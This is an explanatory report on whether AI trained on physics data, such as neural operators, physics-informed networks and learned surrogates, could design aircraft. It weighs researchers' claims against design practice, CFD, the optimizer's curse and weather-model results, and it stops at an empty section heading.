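# Could AI That Has Learned Physics Design an Aircraft? Evidence and Expert Timelines

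## What the claim is, and what designing an aircraft involves

Most well-known AI systems, such as ChatGPT, learned from text. Researchers also train neural networks on physical measurements, or on the output of programs that simulate air, heat and materials. Several researchers and company founders say this kind of AI will help engineers design aircraft, engines and other hardware, and some say it will one day design them itself.

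Anima Anandkumar, a professor of computing and mathematical sciences at Caltech, has argued for AI that learns physics since at least 2024, usually with an aircraft wing as her example. In an April 2024 TED talk, *AI that connects the digital and physical worlds*, Anandkumar (2024) imagined asking ChatGPT for a better wing. She said it might suggest something and might even draw something. She then asked, according to VoiceTube's transcript, "But how do we know this is any good?" and answered that we don't. In Shaastra's *Teaching physics to AI* (2024), published that August, she said that a chatbot will come up with "wacky and interesting designs", but that people want one that works in the real world and "most of the time it won't". She called such wings "science fiction-based designs" in New India Abroad's *Indian American professor Anima Anandkumar on developing AI for new scientific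 discoveries*. Her alternative is a model that learns how air behaves from simulations and real measurements, and can therefore guide the search towards a wing that flies.

She offered the wing as an illustration and did not report any test of chatbot-designed wings. She also has a stake in the answer because she co-founded Accelerated Understanding, a company that sells physics models to businesses. *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* (Anandkumar, 2026) argues that science has plenty of ideas and that testing them is the slow, expensive part. On this view, a system that only proposes ideas adds to the number waiting to be tested, and AI becomes useful when it can predict what an experiment would show. She was still critical of language models in October 2026, when she told Das, in *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems*,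 that they "lack that physical grounding".

### Three strengths of the claim

"AI can design aircraft" covers at least three claims, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

The mildest claim, about analysis, is that AI speeds up one calculation engineers already do, such as finding the drag of a given wing. Aerospace America describes one such model, Shift Wing, trained on more than 3,000 simulations of wings at transonic speed (close to the speed of sound, where shock waves form on the wing). The engineer still chooses the wing, and the model immediately predicts roughly where the shock waves will be.

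The stage claim is that AI carries out a whole stage of the design work, proposing shapes, judging them against targets and improving them. PhysicsX, a UK startup, launched a tool of this kind in December 2024. According to The Next Web's *Dr. Rob's new AI model promises to cut aircraft design time* (2024), the tool was trained on more than 25 million geometries, generates new aeroplane shapes, predicts the lift, drag, stability and structural stress of each, and then adjusts the shape to suit the user. The claimed cut in design time, from months to a few days, is a promise made at launch, so it is weak evidence of what the tool achieves.

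The whole-aircraft claim is that AI can take a set of requirements (how many passengers, how far, from what length of runway) and return a complete aircraft design fit to certify. Paul Eremenko, a founder of P-1 AI, which is building towards this, describes a shortage of design data as a large obstacle in *From Data Centers to Dyson Spheres*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. The podcast gives the example of asking what happens if the wing area of an Airbus A320 grows by 10%, a routine question for any aircraft engineer. To learn the answer from examples, a model would ideally have millions of aeroplane designs. Aviation has produced perhaps a thousand, in formats that do not match, and most of them are private. Simulated designs could fill the gap if the simulations are right.

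Anandkumar's wing example supports the analysis claim and, if the model also proposes shapes, the stage claim. Her TED talk ends with a broader goal, one general model that could help design drones, aircraft and rockets. Latent Space's *We have foundation models for language, not for physics* reports in August 2026 that she still wants a single model that does both simulation and design. Jeff Bezos's company Prometheus is trying to develop AI that can automate the manufacture of complex physical systems. An excellent drag predictor would be good evidence for the analysis claim but very little evidence for the whole-aircraft claim, because drag is a small part of what aircraft designers work on.

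### From requirements to a certified aircraft

A design starts from requirements for the mission, performance, schedule and cost, which a customer usually sets out in a request for proposals. *Purpose & Process* (Raj, 2024), a set of course slides from Virginia Tech, divides the work that follows into three phases and gives a rough share of the staff for each.

About 1% of the people work on conceptual design. They decide what sort of aircraft it will be, including where the wing goes, how many engines it has, and roughly how big and heavy it is. They use simple methods, partly because the shape is not yet detailed enough for more complex ones. Much of their estimating is based on past aircraft. According to *Principles of Flight Vehicle Design*, a textbook chapter from Embry-Riddle, an American aeronautical university, the empty weight of a transport aeroplane is typically 45% to 55% of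 its full take-off weight. The chapter adds that early designs with a predicted fraction far below the historical trend rarely reach production without a substantial redesign or a loss of performance.

Preliminary design takes about 9%. The team refines the chosen concept, starts using large computer codes, does its serious wind-tunnel testing and makes a real cost estimate. Raj's slides describe this as the point where the company stakes its future on the design. Detail design takes the remaining 90%. Engineers draw every part, test components and systems, design the flight controls and start the certification process. Only small changes to the aircraft are possible by this stage. Production designers often want to change a part to make it easier to build, which can add weight or reduce performance, according to lecture notes from IARE, an Indian engineering college.

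Then the manufacturer builds the aircraft, tests it on the ground and in the air, and has to get it certified. Certification is the regulator's formal finding that a design meets the airworthiness rules, and an airliner cannot carry paying passengers without it. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Certification comes last, but its rules apply from the start of design. Embry-Riddle stresses that they constrain the configuration, the safety margins and the layout of the systems, and that a team cannot add compliance afterwards.

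Nine tenths of the labour of designing an aircraft is in detail design, which involves thousands of brackets, wiring runs and test reports, and a model of airflow has little to offer there. An AI that did all of conceptual design would therefore save hardly any labour. It could still be very valuable if it made better decisions, because conceptual design commits nearly 70% of an aircraft's lifetime cost, according to an estimate Raj cites. The estimate comes from a US defence college in 1991, so it reflects military programmes of that era.

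The other difficulty is that no team can finish its part of the design alone. Aerodynamicists want low drag, structural engineers want a strong, light structure, propulsion engineers want efficient engines with room around them, and the controls team wants an aircraft that is stable and responsive. A change made by one team changes the problem for the others. Suppose the aerodynamicists shrink the wing by 10% to cut skin friction, and the weight stays the same. Embry-Riddle gives the stall speed, the slowest speed at which the wing can still hold the aircraft up, as proportional to the square root of weight divided by wing area. The stall speed therefore rises by about 5%, so the aircraft has to land faster and the brakes must absorb about 11% more energy. The smaller wing also gives a smoother ride through gusts, and whether it is a good idea overall depends on the runways the aircraft will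 use.

Weight is the worst problem because any increase leads to further increases. A heavier aircraft needs more lift, which creates more drag, so it needs more thrust and fuel. The bigger engines, the extra fuel and the structure to carry them add weight again, so small early errors grow. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 airliner missed its promised range, payload and fuel burn, and the company had to pay for aerodynamic changes, weight reduction and engine upgrades after certification.

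In 1986 the Rutan Voyager flew round the world without stopping or refuelling. Embry-Riddle presents it as a rare case of an aircraft designed for a single goal. Fuel made up more than 70% of its take-off weight, and its designers cut strength, landing loads and handling to the least that would survive one trip. The flight succeeded, but an airline could not have used the aircraft. Any automatic optimiser, learned or not, that has range as its only target will head towards something like Voyager unless a person writes the margins, runway limits and certification rules into the problem.

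### What one per cent is worth

Aircraft designers care about gains that look tiny, and a short calculation shows why. The standard estimate of how far an aircraft can cruise is the Breguet range equation:

range = (V/c) × (L/D) × ln(W0/W1)

V is the cruising speed. The engine's specific fuel consumption, c, is the weight of fuel it burns per hour for each unit of thrust. L/D, the lift-to-drag ratio, measures aerodynamic efficiency. W0 and W1 are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise, and ln is the natural logarithm.

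In level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so the thrust needed is the weight divided by L/D. The engine burns fuel in proportion to thrust, so a heavier aircraft burns fuel faster. Each small weight of fuel dW carries the aircraft a distance of (V/c) × (L/D) × dW/W. Adding up these distances as the weight falls from W0 to W1 gives the logarithm in the formula. This assumes that V, c and L/D stay constant, which in practice means that the aircraft climbs slowly as it gets lighter. Embry-Riddle's *Flight Range & Endurance* derives a different formula for a jet that stays at one altitude.

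Radovitzky's MIT lecture slides, *Breguet Range Equation* (2021), show that V/c equals the overall efficiency of the engines times the energy in a kilogram of fuel, divided by the acceleration of gravity. His typical values are 40 megajoules per kilogram for jet fuel, an efficiency of 0.2 to 0.4, and an L/D of 15 to 20. For a long-haul airliner with an efficiency of 0.35 and an L/D of 18, V/c is about 1,430 km. If the airliner starts its cruise at 300 tonnes and burns 100 tonnes of fuel, multiplying V/c by L/D and by ln(300/200), which is 0.405, gives a range of about 10,400 km.

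Raising L/D by 1%, from 18 to 18.18, also raises the range by 1%, about 104 km. An airline would more likely fly the same route on less fuel. The aircraft could then start at 298.8 tonnes and still land at 200, saving 1.2 tonnes of fuel per flight. The saving is slightly more than 1% because a smaller fuel load takes less fuel to carry. Over 350 such flights a year, one aircraft would save about 420 tonnes.

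Published figures are close to this. New Atlas reports that the airline Swiss expected to save 4,800 tonnes of fuel a year, about 1%, by applying a drag-reducing film to twelve Boeing 777s. That is 400 tonnes, or nearly half a million dollars, per aircraft. AviTrader's *Boeing Delivers First 777-300ER with Fuel-Efficiency Enhancements to Air France* reports that a 1.4% improvement saves about 757,000 litres a year per aircraft, or roughly 430 tonnes for each 1%.

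By the same arithmetic, extra weight can easily cancel the gain. Suppose the better L/D comes from a longer wing that needs a heavier structure. If the structure adds about 2.4 tonnes, the aircraft is back to burning 100 tonnes of fuel, but a program that modeled only the airflow would still rate the design as an improvement.

It also sets a standard for the analysis claim. If designers are trying to improve L/D by 1%, they cannot use a tool whose error varies by 3% from one wing to the next to choose between two good wings. A constant 3% error would not matter here, because it cancels in the comparison. A tool with varying error could still be useful early on, for ruling out bad shapes.

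### Solvers, wind tunnels and regulators

Engineers first calculate L/D for a new shape, then measure it. Partial differential equations, or PDEs, describe how air moves. They relate how quickly quantities such as pressure and velocity change in time to how they vary from place to place. Under the equations for air, mass, momentum and energy can move around but cannot appear from nowhere. No known formula solves these equations for the flow round a whole aircraft, so engineers use a solver, a program that finds an approximate numerical answer. For air and other fluids, this is called computational fluid dynamics, or CFD.

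A typical CFD solver divides the space around the wing into millions of small cells and stores a few values for each one, such as pressure, velocity and temperature. It calculates how much mass, momentum and energy crosses each face between neighbouring cells, updates the values, and repeats until they barely change. The solver then adds up pressure and friction over the wing's surface to get lift and drag.

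Turbulence makes airflow simulation computationally demanding. The air next to a wing breaks up into eddies, from about a metre across to far less than a millimetre, and the small ones affect the drag. A solver cannot capture an eddy smaller than its cells. Halving the cell width gives eight times as many cells and usually requires halving the time steps too, so the computation grows sixteenfold. Filling one cubic metre with cells a tenth of a millimetre wide takes a trillion cells. Direct numerical simulation, which computes every eddy, is therefore not feasible for a full-size airliner in everyday design work.

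So engineers approximate. Large-eddy simulation computes the big eddies and uses a simplified formula for the small ones. Industry mostly uses methods that need less computation, which average over all the eddies and model their combined effect. Anandkumar argues in her essay that choosing the right approximation can take deep expertise, that the chosen one may still not be the best available, and that even the approximate solution is often too slow to be practical. She wants learned models to overcome these limitations.

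Embry-Riddle's chapter recommends not using CFD at all in the early stages, because building the grid of cells for a new concept can take many weeks, the early shape lacks the detail needed for a meaningful result, and the attractive images create false confidence. It argues that AI tools have increased this false confidence by encouraging people to believe that almost any shape they can imagine will fly. A learned simulator would remove the weeks of waiting, which is a reason to use one earlier, but it would not supply the missing detail. A simulator trained only on solver output will also reproduce the errors caused by the solver's approximations, which is one reason to add measurements to the training data. Aerospace America reports that the aircraft maker Otto Aviation is doing this with wind-tunnel and flight-test data.

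Engineers check the calculations in wind tunnels, but a small model may not behave like the full-size aircraft. For it to do so, two numbers should match: the Mach number, which is speed relative to the speed of sound, and the Reynolds number, which compares the momentum of the air with its stickiness and depends on size. A small model in ordinary air at the right Mach number has too low a Reynolds number, and Embry-Riddle notes that matching both may be impossible in practice. Some programmes therefore fly a reduced-scale aircraft first, as the X-48 project did in 2007 with a blended wing body, a shape in which the wing and fuselage merge. The checking can take a long time. Boeing's truss-braced airliner, with long thin wings held up by struts, had been studied with CFD and in wind tunnels for more than a decade when NASA put $425 million towards a full-size test aircraft.

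Flight tests and regulators are needed because each earlier method rests on assumptions. Embry-Riddle argues that flight simulators, however realistic they look, reproduce the assumptions engineers built into them, so they can expose problems early but cannot verify performance. The same reasoning applies to a neural network that learned from simulations. Engineers might come to trust it more over time, as they did solvers, but only by checking its predictions against aircraft that have flown. Designers remain responsible whatever tools they use.

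### Where the physics sits

People who say that an AI "understands physics" may have any of three quite different systems in mind.

A learned simulator is a neural network that trains on solver output or measurements and then predicts physical behaviour directly, for instance the pressure over a wing from the wing's shape. Papers often call it a surrogate. The neural operators that Anandkumar's group invented, which can work at any resolution, are learned simulators. A world model learns, often from video, to predict how a scene will change, such as a cup sliding off a table and falling. Business Standard's *AI founders who walked away from Bezos' Prometheus to model the universe* names companies overseen by the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li among those building world models. These models should be useful for robots, but a wing designer needs to know the drag to within a per cent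 or so, and a camera can't see most of what determines it.

In the remaining case, the language model itself need not have learned much physics, because a separate solver does the physics calculations. The model acts as an agent, working over many steps with outside tools. It writes a file that describes a wing, runs the solver on it, reads the lift and drag, changes the shape and tries again.

Anandkumar's wing example almost entirely leaves out this case. In the Shaastra interview, she says that a chatbot asked for tomorrow's weather might look it up in an app, and she counts this as a weakness because the chatbot "can't internally simulate" the weather. For engineering, it is hard to see why it should matter whether the model worked out a correct number internally or got it from a program that could. Her objection is strong against a chatbot that answers from memory, but much weaker against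 one that can use a solver.

Her point about computing time still holds. An agent that has to wait for a solver each time can try only as many shapes as the available computing time allows, while learned simulators, by her account, run ten thousand to a million times faster than solvers in many areas. But she concedes in her essay that standard data-driven AI does badly at extrapolation, meaning prediction for cases unlike the training data, and tends to be overconfident when it fails. Latent Space adds that open datasets in many physical fields have tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, which is tiny by the standards of language models. A new kind of aircraft is, almost by definition, unlike the training data. A solver is slow, but it still solves the equations for an unfamiliar shape, so an agent could use a learned simulator to sort through thousands of candidates and run the solver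 only on the few that look promising.

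## How a model learns physics and how a design is drawn from it

Most learned simulators for engineering learn physics from the output of a solver. An engineer runs the solver on a few thousand combinations of wing shape and flight conditions and stores each result as a pair. The input is the wing's shape, speed and angle to the air, and the output is the flow field, which is the pressure and velocity at every point around the wing. A neural network then predicts the field for each input. Its parameters start out random, so its first predictions are nonsense. The training program averages the squared difference between the predicted and computed fields over all the points and pairs, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces this average. After many rounds, the network reproduces the stored fields closely. If there were enough pairs, it also predicts well for wings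 that fall between those in the training data.

This training procedure does not include the laws of motion and would work just as well for predicting house prices. If the trained network roughly conserves mass, that is because mass was conserved in all its training examples.

### The Fourier neural operator

An ordinary image network learns on one grid of points, and its error tends to grow when the grid changes. This is a problem in engineering, where one solver run may use much finer cells than the next. In mathematics, an operator is a rule that turns one function into another, such as a wing's shape into a pressure field. A neural operator is designed to learn such a rule without being tied to one grid.

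Anandkumar traces the idea to linear PDEs, in which doubling the cause doubles the effect. Suppose a(y) is the heat supplied at each point y of a metal plate, and u(x) is the resulting temperature at x. The solution is a sum of influences:

u(x) = ∫ κ(x, y) a(y) dy

The kernel, κ(x, y), is the amount by which heat at y warms the point x. Anyone who knew κ could find the temperature for any arrangement of heaters by summing their contributions. A neural operator learns its kernels from examples. The equations for air are nonlinear, so the network stacks several of these sums and applies a simple nonlinear function after each one.

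Doing the sum directly is slow. A 64 × 64 grid has 4,096 points, and each needs a contribution from all the others, which takes about 17 million multiplications. Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, avoided most of this work by assuming that κ depends only on the separation between x and y. The sum then becomes a plain multiplication once the field is written as a combination of waves. The fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm, finds those waves in something like 4,096 × 12 steps. Each layer of their network computes

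v_new(x) = σ( W v(x) + F⁻¹( R · F(v) )(x) )

Here v(x) is a list of numbers the network holds at each point. F splits v into waves. The layer keeps only the longest waves, typically 12 in each direction, and R multiplies each by its own learned matrix. F⁻¹ adds the waves back up into a field. W is another learned matrix, which acts on each point separately, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function that can recreate some of the short waves the layer dropped. A small network before the first layer expands the input into v, and another after the fourth layer turns v into the pressure or velocity.

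Waves suit air because each one stretches across the whole region. A change near an aircraft's nose can affect the flow near its tail. A Fourier layer passes on such effects in one step, while a convolutional network (the usual kind for images) needs many layers, as *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) explains. The fast transform needs evenly spaced points, but engineers crowd the cells near a wing's surface. One fix is to add a different kind of layer at the start to move the data onto an even grid, and another at the end to move it back.

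The numbers in R apply to waves rather than grid points. A wave with three crests has three crests on a grid 64 or 256 points across, so the same network runs on both. Li and colleagues trained theirs on 64 × 64 flows and ran it at 256 × 256 without further training. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview for a research fellowship programme, Anandkumar compares this to vector graphics, which keep their shape at any zoom, while pixels blur.

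The analogy overstates what the method can do, because a network can run on a finer grid without being accurate there. A grid with 16 points across can represent at most eight full waves, so training on it gives a network no information about finer detail. *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators* (Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues, 2025) tested Fourier neural operators at resolutions other than the one they were trained on. The predictions contained false stripes. Errors rose even when the researchers filtered the test flows to contain only waves present in training and changed only the spacing of the points. On their turbulent-flow data, the error varied about tenfold with the test resolution.

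Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, proved that no method can avoid this in general. They constructed a family of problems whose answers agree at every point of a coarse grid but differ between the points. A model can learn the coarse answer perfectly from one example, but it cannot learn the values between the points from any number of examples. Accuracy on a finer grid is possible if the answers are smooth, because a smooth function cannot change much between two nearby points. Air pressure is smooth almost everywhere, but at a shock wave it jumps over a distance far smaller than any practical grid cell, so the guarantee is weakest where the designer of a transonic wing needs it.

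The practical remedy is to train on data at several resolutions. Sakarvadia and colleagues got much better results by mixing a little fine data into a large amount of coarse data, which takes less compute to generate. Anandkumar's group also trains this way, starting with coarse data and finishing with fine.

### Adding the equations to the training

A network can also learn from the PDE itself. Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional relative of the equations for air, is

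∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − ν ∂²u/∂x² = 0

where u is velocity and ν is viscosity. Put the network's predicted u into the left-hand side, and whatever comes out instead of zero is the residual. A training program can compute the residual at any point without running a solver, square it, and add it to the error it is trying to reduce.

Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, built physics-informed neural networks on this penalty. These networks use no solver output, only the known values at the start and at the edges. For Burgers' equation, the researchers supplied 100 such values and penalised the residual at 10,000 other points. The result differed from the exact solution by less than 0.1%, even though the solution develops a steep front that is hard for solvers to compute. The method was unreliable, however. With 40 known values, the error was about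 1% with 7,000 penalty points and 46% with 8,000.

A network of this kind also solves only one case, so it has to be trained again for each new wing. Anandkumar says the training often fails for practical problems that change over time, and that when it succeeds it is typically no faster than a solver.

Her group responded by using both sources. In *Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Learning Partial Differential Equations*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2021) trained a neural operator on coarse solver data and penalized its residual on a finer grid, so that the equation could supply detail the data lacked. In tests on grids finer than the data, the penalty cut the error on the finest grid from 3.8% to 0.4% for Burgers' equation, and from 9.5% to 1.6% for flow through a porous material. For a turbulent flow, the problem most like an aircraft's, the error fell only from 8.3% to 6.0%.

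Sakarvadia and colleagues found that the same kind of penalty made their networks less accurate. The network trained on data alone did better than the penalised networks at every weight they tested, and accuracy fell as the residual was given more weight. They suspect that the combined error is hard to minimise. So the results may depend on how well the training went, and an engineer can't assume that adding the equations will help.

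A tiny residual does not guarantee a tiny error. For example, if an equation requires u to have zero slope everywhere and u is fixed at 0 on the left edge, the correct solution is 0 everywhere. A wrong solution could be 0 on the left half and 5 on the right half, with a nearly vertical step between them. Its slope is zero outside the step, so the residual is zero unless a penalty point falls inside the step. *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations* (2026) describes the same failure in harder problems, where a network reaches a small training error while approximating the wrong solution. The paper's remedy is to measure the residual in a way that provably tracks the error.

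For aircraft, engineers must also decide which equations to penalise the network for violating. The full equations for air only hold on a grid fine enough for the smallest eddies. *Machine learning accelerated computational fluid dynamics* (Kochkov, Smith and colleagues, 2021) puts these at around a millionth of a metre for a wing two metres from front to back. An engineer could instead use the averaged equations in industry solvers, but then the network would take on the errors of the averaging.

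### Replacing the solver or repairing it

Coarse grids introduce errors because the solver stores only the average velocity in each cell. Suppose the air in one half of a cell moves at 1 m/s and the air in the other half at 3 m/s. The momentum that the air carries depends on the square of the velocity. The solver squares the average, 2, to get 4, but the true average of the squares is 5. Engineers add a term, called a closure, to make up for what the averaging loses. In large-eddy simulation, the closure is the simplified formula for the small eddies, and a neural network can be trained to replace that formula.

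Kochkov and colleagues tried two versions. In learned correction, an ordinary solver takes one step on a coarse grid and a network adds an adjustment to the result. In learned interpolation, the network works inside the step. The solver has average velocities for the cells but needs velocities at the faces between them, which it normally estimates with a fixed formula. The network instead computes the weights for that estimate from the local flow. The rest of the solver is unchanged, so the simulation still conserves momentum and the air can't pile up. In two-dimensional turbulence, the solver with the network was as accurate as an ordinary one with cells eight to ten times narrower. The network made each step about 12 times slower, but the coarser grid saved enough work that the whole run was 40 to 80 times faster.

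Anandkumar describes the choice as "replace with AI or augment with AI" and argues for replacing. Her neural operators run far faster than a repaired solver, and she says combining a solver with a network often slows things down. She also says repaired solvers are typically not differentiable, which makes them poor tools for design. The solver from Kochkov's team is an exception, because they wrote it in a programming framework that computes derivatives automatically.

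Her most interesting argument is mathematical. Many different fine flows look identical on a coarse grid and then develop differently, so a network given only the coarse grid can't determine which correction is right. *Coarse Graining with Neural Operators for Simulating Chaotic Systems* (2024), from her group, proves that learned closures in general can't reproduce the long-term statistics of a chaotic system, however large the network. This matters for aircraft because the drag of a turbulent flow is a long-term average. The proof covers only corrections that the network adds on the coarse grid, and it is less clearly relevant to the averaging methods that most of industry uses.

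The case for keeping the solver is that it conserves mass and momentum by construction, on any shape. An engineer who doubts its answer can also refine it by using smaller cells and see whether it changes. A neural operator that learned only from data can't be improved this way. Li and colleagues concede in their 2021 paper that such a network, unlike a conventional solver, cannot get arbitrarily close to the truth by using a higher resolution.

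### Following the gradient to a shape

Inverse design starts from the performance wanted and works back to a shape. Trial and error is one way to do it, but a learned simulator offers something better. The network is a long chain of simple functions, so a computer can differentiate it, and one backward pass through the chain shows how the predicted drag would respond to a small change in every number that describes the shape. The program then moves the shape a little in the direction that lowers drag, predicts again, and repeats:

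new shape = old shape − step × ∂(drag)/∂(shape)

The program also has to hold lift, wing thickness and other requirements fixed, or it will shrink the wing to nothing. Anandkumar's group used a learned model in this way to optimise the shape of small triangles inside a medical catheter.

A second route is to train a network in the reverse direction, to predict the shape from the flow. Li and colleagues compared the two routes on the porous-material problem, recovering a material from the flow through it, and the reverse network was more accurate. In that task a solution certainly exists, but a designer may ask for a pressure over a wing that no wing can produce, and the reverse network will still return a shape.

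Gradients are not new to aerodynamics. The obvious way to get them from a solver is to change one shape variable at a time and run the solver again, but a wing with 153 variables then needs 154 runs for a single step. The adjoint method, which aerodynamicists have used for decades, needs the equivalent of about two. Write the solver's equations as r(u, s) = 0, where u is the flow and s is the shape. If the shape changes, the flow has to change too, so that r stays at zero. Working out that change separately for each variable is the slow part. The adjoint method instead solves one extra set of equations for a quantity λ:

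(∂r/∂u)ᵀ λ = ∂(drag)/∂u

λ shows how much the drag would change if something disturbed the equations slightly in each cell. The shape does not appear on the right-hand side, so one λ serves every shape variable:

d(drag)/ds = ∂(drag)/∂s − λᵀ ∂r/∂s

The backward pass through a neural network applies the same method to a different chain of calculations, so differentiability in design is not unique to AI. The learned simulator adds speed, which lets a search start from thousands of different shapes. This matters because either kind of gradient on its own leads only to the best design near the starting point.

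The adjoint gradient does have one large advantage, since it comes from the solver's own equations. A network trained to predict drag accurately can still be wrong about how drag changes with shape. Suppose that lengthening part of the wing by a millimetre really adds 0.1% to the drag, and that the network's error swings between +0.3% and −0.3% in waves 10 mm long. The error never exceeds 0.3%, but it changes by up to 0.19% per millimetre. In some places the network will therefore predict that drag falls as the part gets longer, and the search will lengthen it, which increases the real drag.

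A direct comparison of the two would be useful. In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) test methods that search for better wings. They credit the adjoint method with making gradient-based shape optimisation practical but do not include it in their comparison, and they say their results do not show whether the methods they tested can compete with normal aerodynamic practice.

### Why the winning design disappoints

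A fast simulator lets a designer try thousands of shapes and keep the best. Suppose there are 4,096 candidate wings, the number of learned predictions WingBench allows in one search, and each has an L/D of exactly 18. Suppose also that the simulator is good by most standards, with predictions that are right on average and random errors that have a standard deviation of 2%.

The search picks the wing with the highest prediction. Since the wings are identical in quality, that is the wing whose prediction errs furthest on the high side. A normally distributed error exceeds 3.5 standard deviations about once in 4,300 draws, so the largest of 4,096 errors should be near that, and it averages about 3.6. With a standard deviation of 2%, that is an error of roughly 7%, in a field where designers work hard for a 1% improvement. The chosen wing has a predicted L/D of about 19.3, but the engineer's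 solver gives 18.

Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. When all the wings are equal, the engineer's pick is worse than predicted but no worse than the others. Now suppose that one of the 4,096 really is 5% better than the rest. Because thousands of other wings could score well by luck, the simulator will rank it first only about one time in seven. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) calls the designer's loss in the other six cases regret, and only the true test can reveal it. If the engineer runs the solver on the top 32 wings instead of the top one, the chance that the better wing is among them rises to just over half.

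The example is unrealistic in two ways. Similar wings tend to have similar errors, so 4,096 candidates are really far fewer independent draws, which makes the gap smaller. But errors are larger on unusual shapes, which a search seeks out, and this makes the gap larger. Suppose 100 of the 4,096 wings are unusual and have a standard deviation of 6% instead of 2%. The most overestimated of those 100 will look about 15% better than it is, and it will beat all the ordinary wings almost every time. These wings would barely affect the simulator's average accuracy in a test, because they are only 2.4% of the candidates.

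Real searches show the effect. In one WingBench run, the learned simulator predicted an L/D of 35.70 for a wing, nearly 8% above the solver's 33.15. In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), a study of electronic power modules, predictions were about a quarter too optimistic for the designs that the search chose for low stress in a ceramic layer. The researchers ran the solver on designs the search had picked and retrained the model on the results. Two rounds of this removed most of the error for the best compromise designs, but the search never found a design with lower ceramic stress than the best one already in the database.

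A model that is accurate on average can still lead to a bad choice. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), which concerns choosing treatments from past data, constructs a case in which a straight-line model is accurate and well calibrated on its data. The line slopes upwards, so the model predicts the greatest benefit at the far end of the treatment range, where there is almost no data and the real benefit is zero.

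### Going beyond the training data

Anandkumar and her critics agree that a network fitted only to data is unreliable on cases far from that data. They disagree about how much it can help to build physics into the network, which Anandkumar proposes doing with symmetries and equations.

A symmetry is a change that leaves the physics the same. If an engineer turns a wing and the wind together by 30 degrees, the forces turn with them. A network with this rule built in doesn't need separate examples for every direction. Anandkumar credits a symmetry of this kind, the geometry of the sphere, with keeping her group's weather model stable over months of simulated time. But a symmetry only connects cases that differ by such a change. Rotating an airliner doesn't produce a blended wing body, so symmetries reduce the number of examples a network needs but don't extend what it has learned to a new type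 of aircraft.

Training on the equations can cover more shapes because the equations hold for every shape. Li and colleagues point out that a training program can generate unlimited new cases and penalise the residual on each without running a solver. This widens the range of shapes the network is trained on, but the range is still limited. For a shape outside it, they propose continuing to train the network on that one shape until the residual is small. This is reasonable, but it means solving the equations by optimisation, which brings back the difficulties of physics-informed neural networks and loses some of the speed.

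Kochkov and colleagues got good results with a different approach, in which the network sees only a small neighbourhood of the flow. The air around a new wing may still consist of patches much like those in the training data. They trained the network to repair a solver, using one kind of stirred turbulence, and the repaired solver stayed accurate in a larger region, in turbulence left to die away, and at a higher Reynolds number. Networks that replaced the solver generalised less well, and Kochkov and colleagues attribute the difference to the physics that the solver enforces. This is good evidence that built-in physics can help with extrapolation, though it comes from two-dimensional flows and favours repairing the solver over replacing it. The repaired solver would presumably fail if the new flow had a local feature missing from training, such as a shock wave.

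Sakarvadia and colleagues are more pessimistic. They say that these models, like all machine learning models, typically cannot generalise beyond their training data. Anandkumar accepts that there are limits, noting that some AI weather models miss storms too rare to appear in their training data.

It is also hard to tell which wings are beyond the data. The dataset behind WingBench has 4,239 wings, each described by 38 numbers. Trying only a high and a low value for each number would give 2³⁸ combinations, or about 275 billion. Almost every wing that a search tries is therefore a new combination, even if each of its numbers is ordinary. Networks often handle new combinations well because much of the flow changes gradually with shape, but an engineer can't tell from the 38 numbers how well a network will handle a given wing.

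The residual helps somewhat, because the engineer can compute it for the new wing without running the solver to the end. A large residual is a clear warning that the prediction is wrong, but a small one does not prove that it is right, as the example of the step shows.

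## Learned simulators tested against solvers and measurements

Researchers have tested learned simulators far more thoroughly on weather than on aircraft. Air over a continent obeys the same physical laws as air over a wing, and forecasts can be checked against the real weather within days. Training data are also plentiful. Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, a complete record of past weather (a "reanalysis") that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining decades of observations with a physics-based model. The models learn to predict the state of the atmosphere from its state a few hours earlier, often six. They extend the forecast to ten or fifteen days by using each prediction as the input for the next.

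### Weather forecasts

FourCastNet, a weather model related to the Fourier neural operator, was an early success. In *FourCastNet*, Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) reported that it ran 80,000 times faster than a leading physics-based system while "approaching" the best accuracy. It was still clearly less accurate on a common test: predicting, five days ahead, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 km up. On the weather of 2018, its typical error was about 47 metres, against 34 for ECMWF's physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* reported an error of 30 metres for Pangu-Weather, a network that the Chinese company Huawei trained on 39 years of ERA5 data.

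Forecasters also want to know how uncertain a forecast is, so they run an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts that spread out as the weather becomes less predictable. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025), including Anandkumar, built *FourCastNet 3*, a network that produces ensembles directly by taking random noise as an extra input. They trained it on ERA5 from 1980 to 2016 and tested it on 2020. Its 50-member ensemble was more accurate than the IFS ensemble, the standard for physics-based forecasting, and nearly matched GenCast, a slower network from Google DeepMind. A 15-day forecast takes a minute on one graphics processor (GPU). The IFS needs about an hour on 96 ordinary processors, though its grid is finer, with points 9 km apart instead of about 28.

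Tests on observed storms are a useful check, because ERA5 is itself partly the output of a model. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts with the recorded paths of tropical cyclones. FourCastNet 3 forecast the storm's position better than the IFS ensemble for 58% of the 106 storms from 2021 to 2023 that could be scored. FGN, a newer network, did so for about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025.

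### Storms stronger than any in the training data

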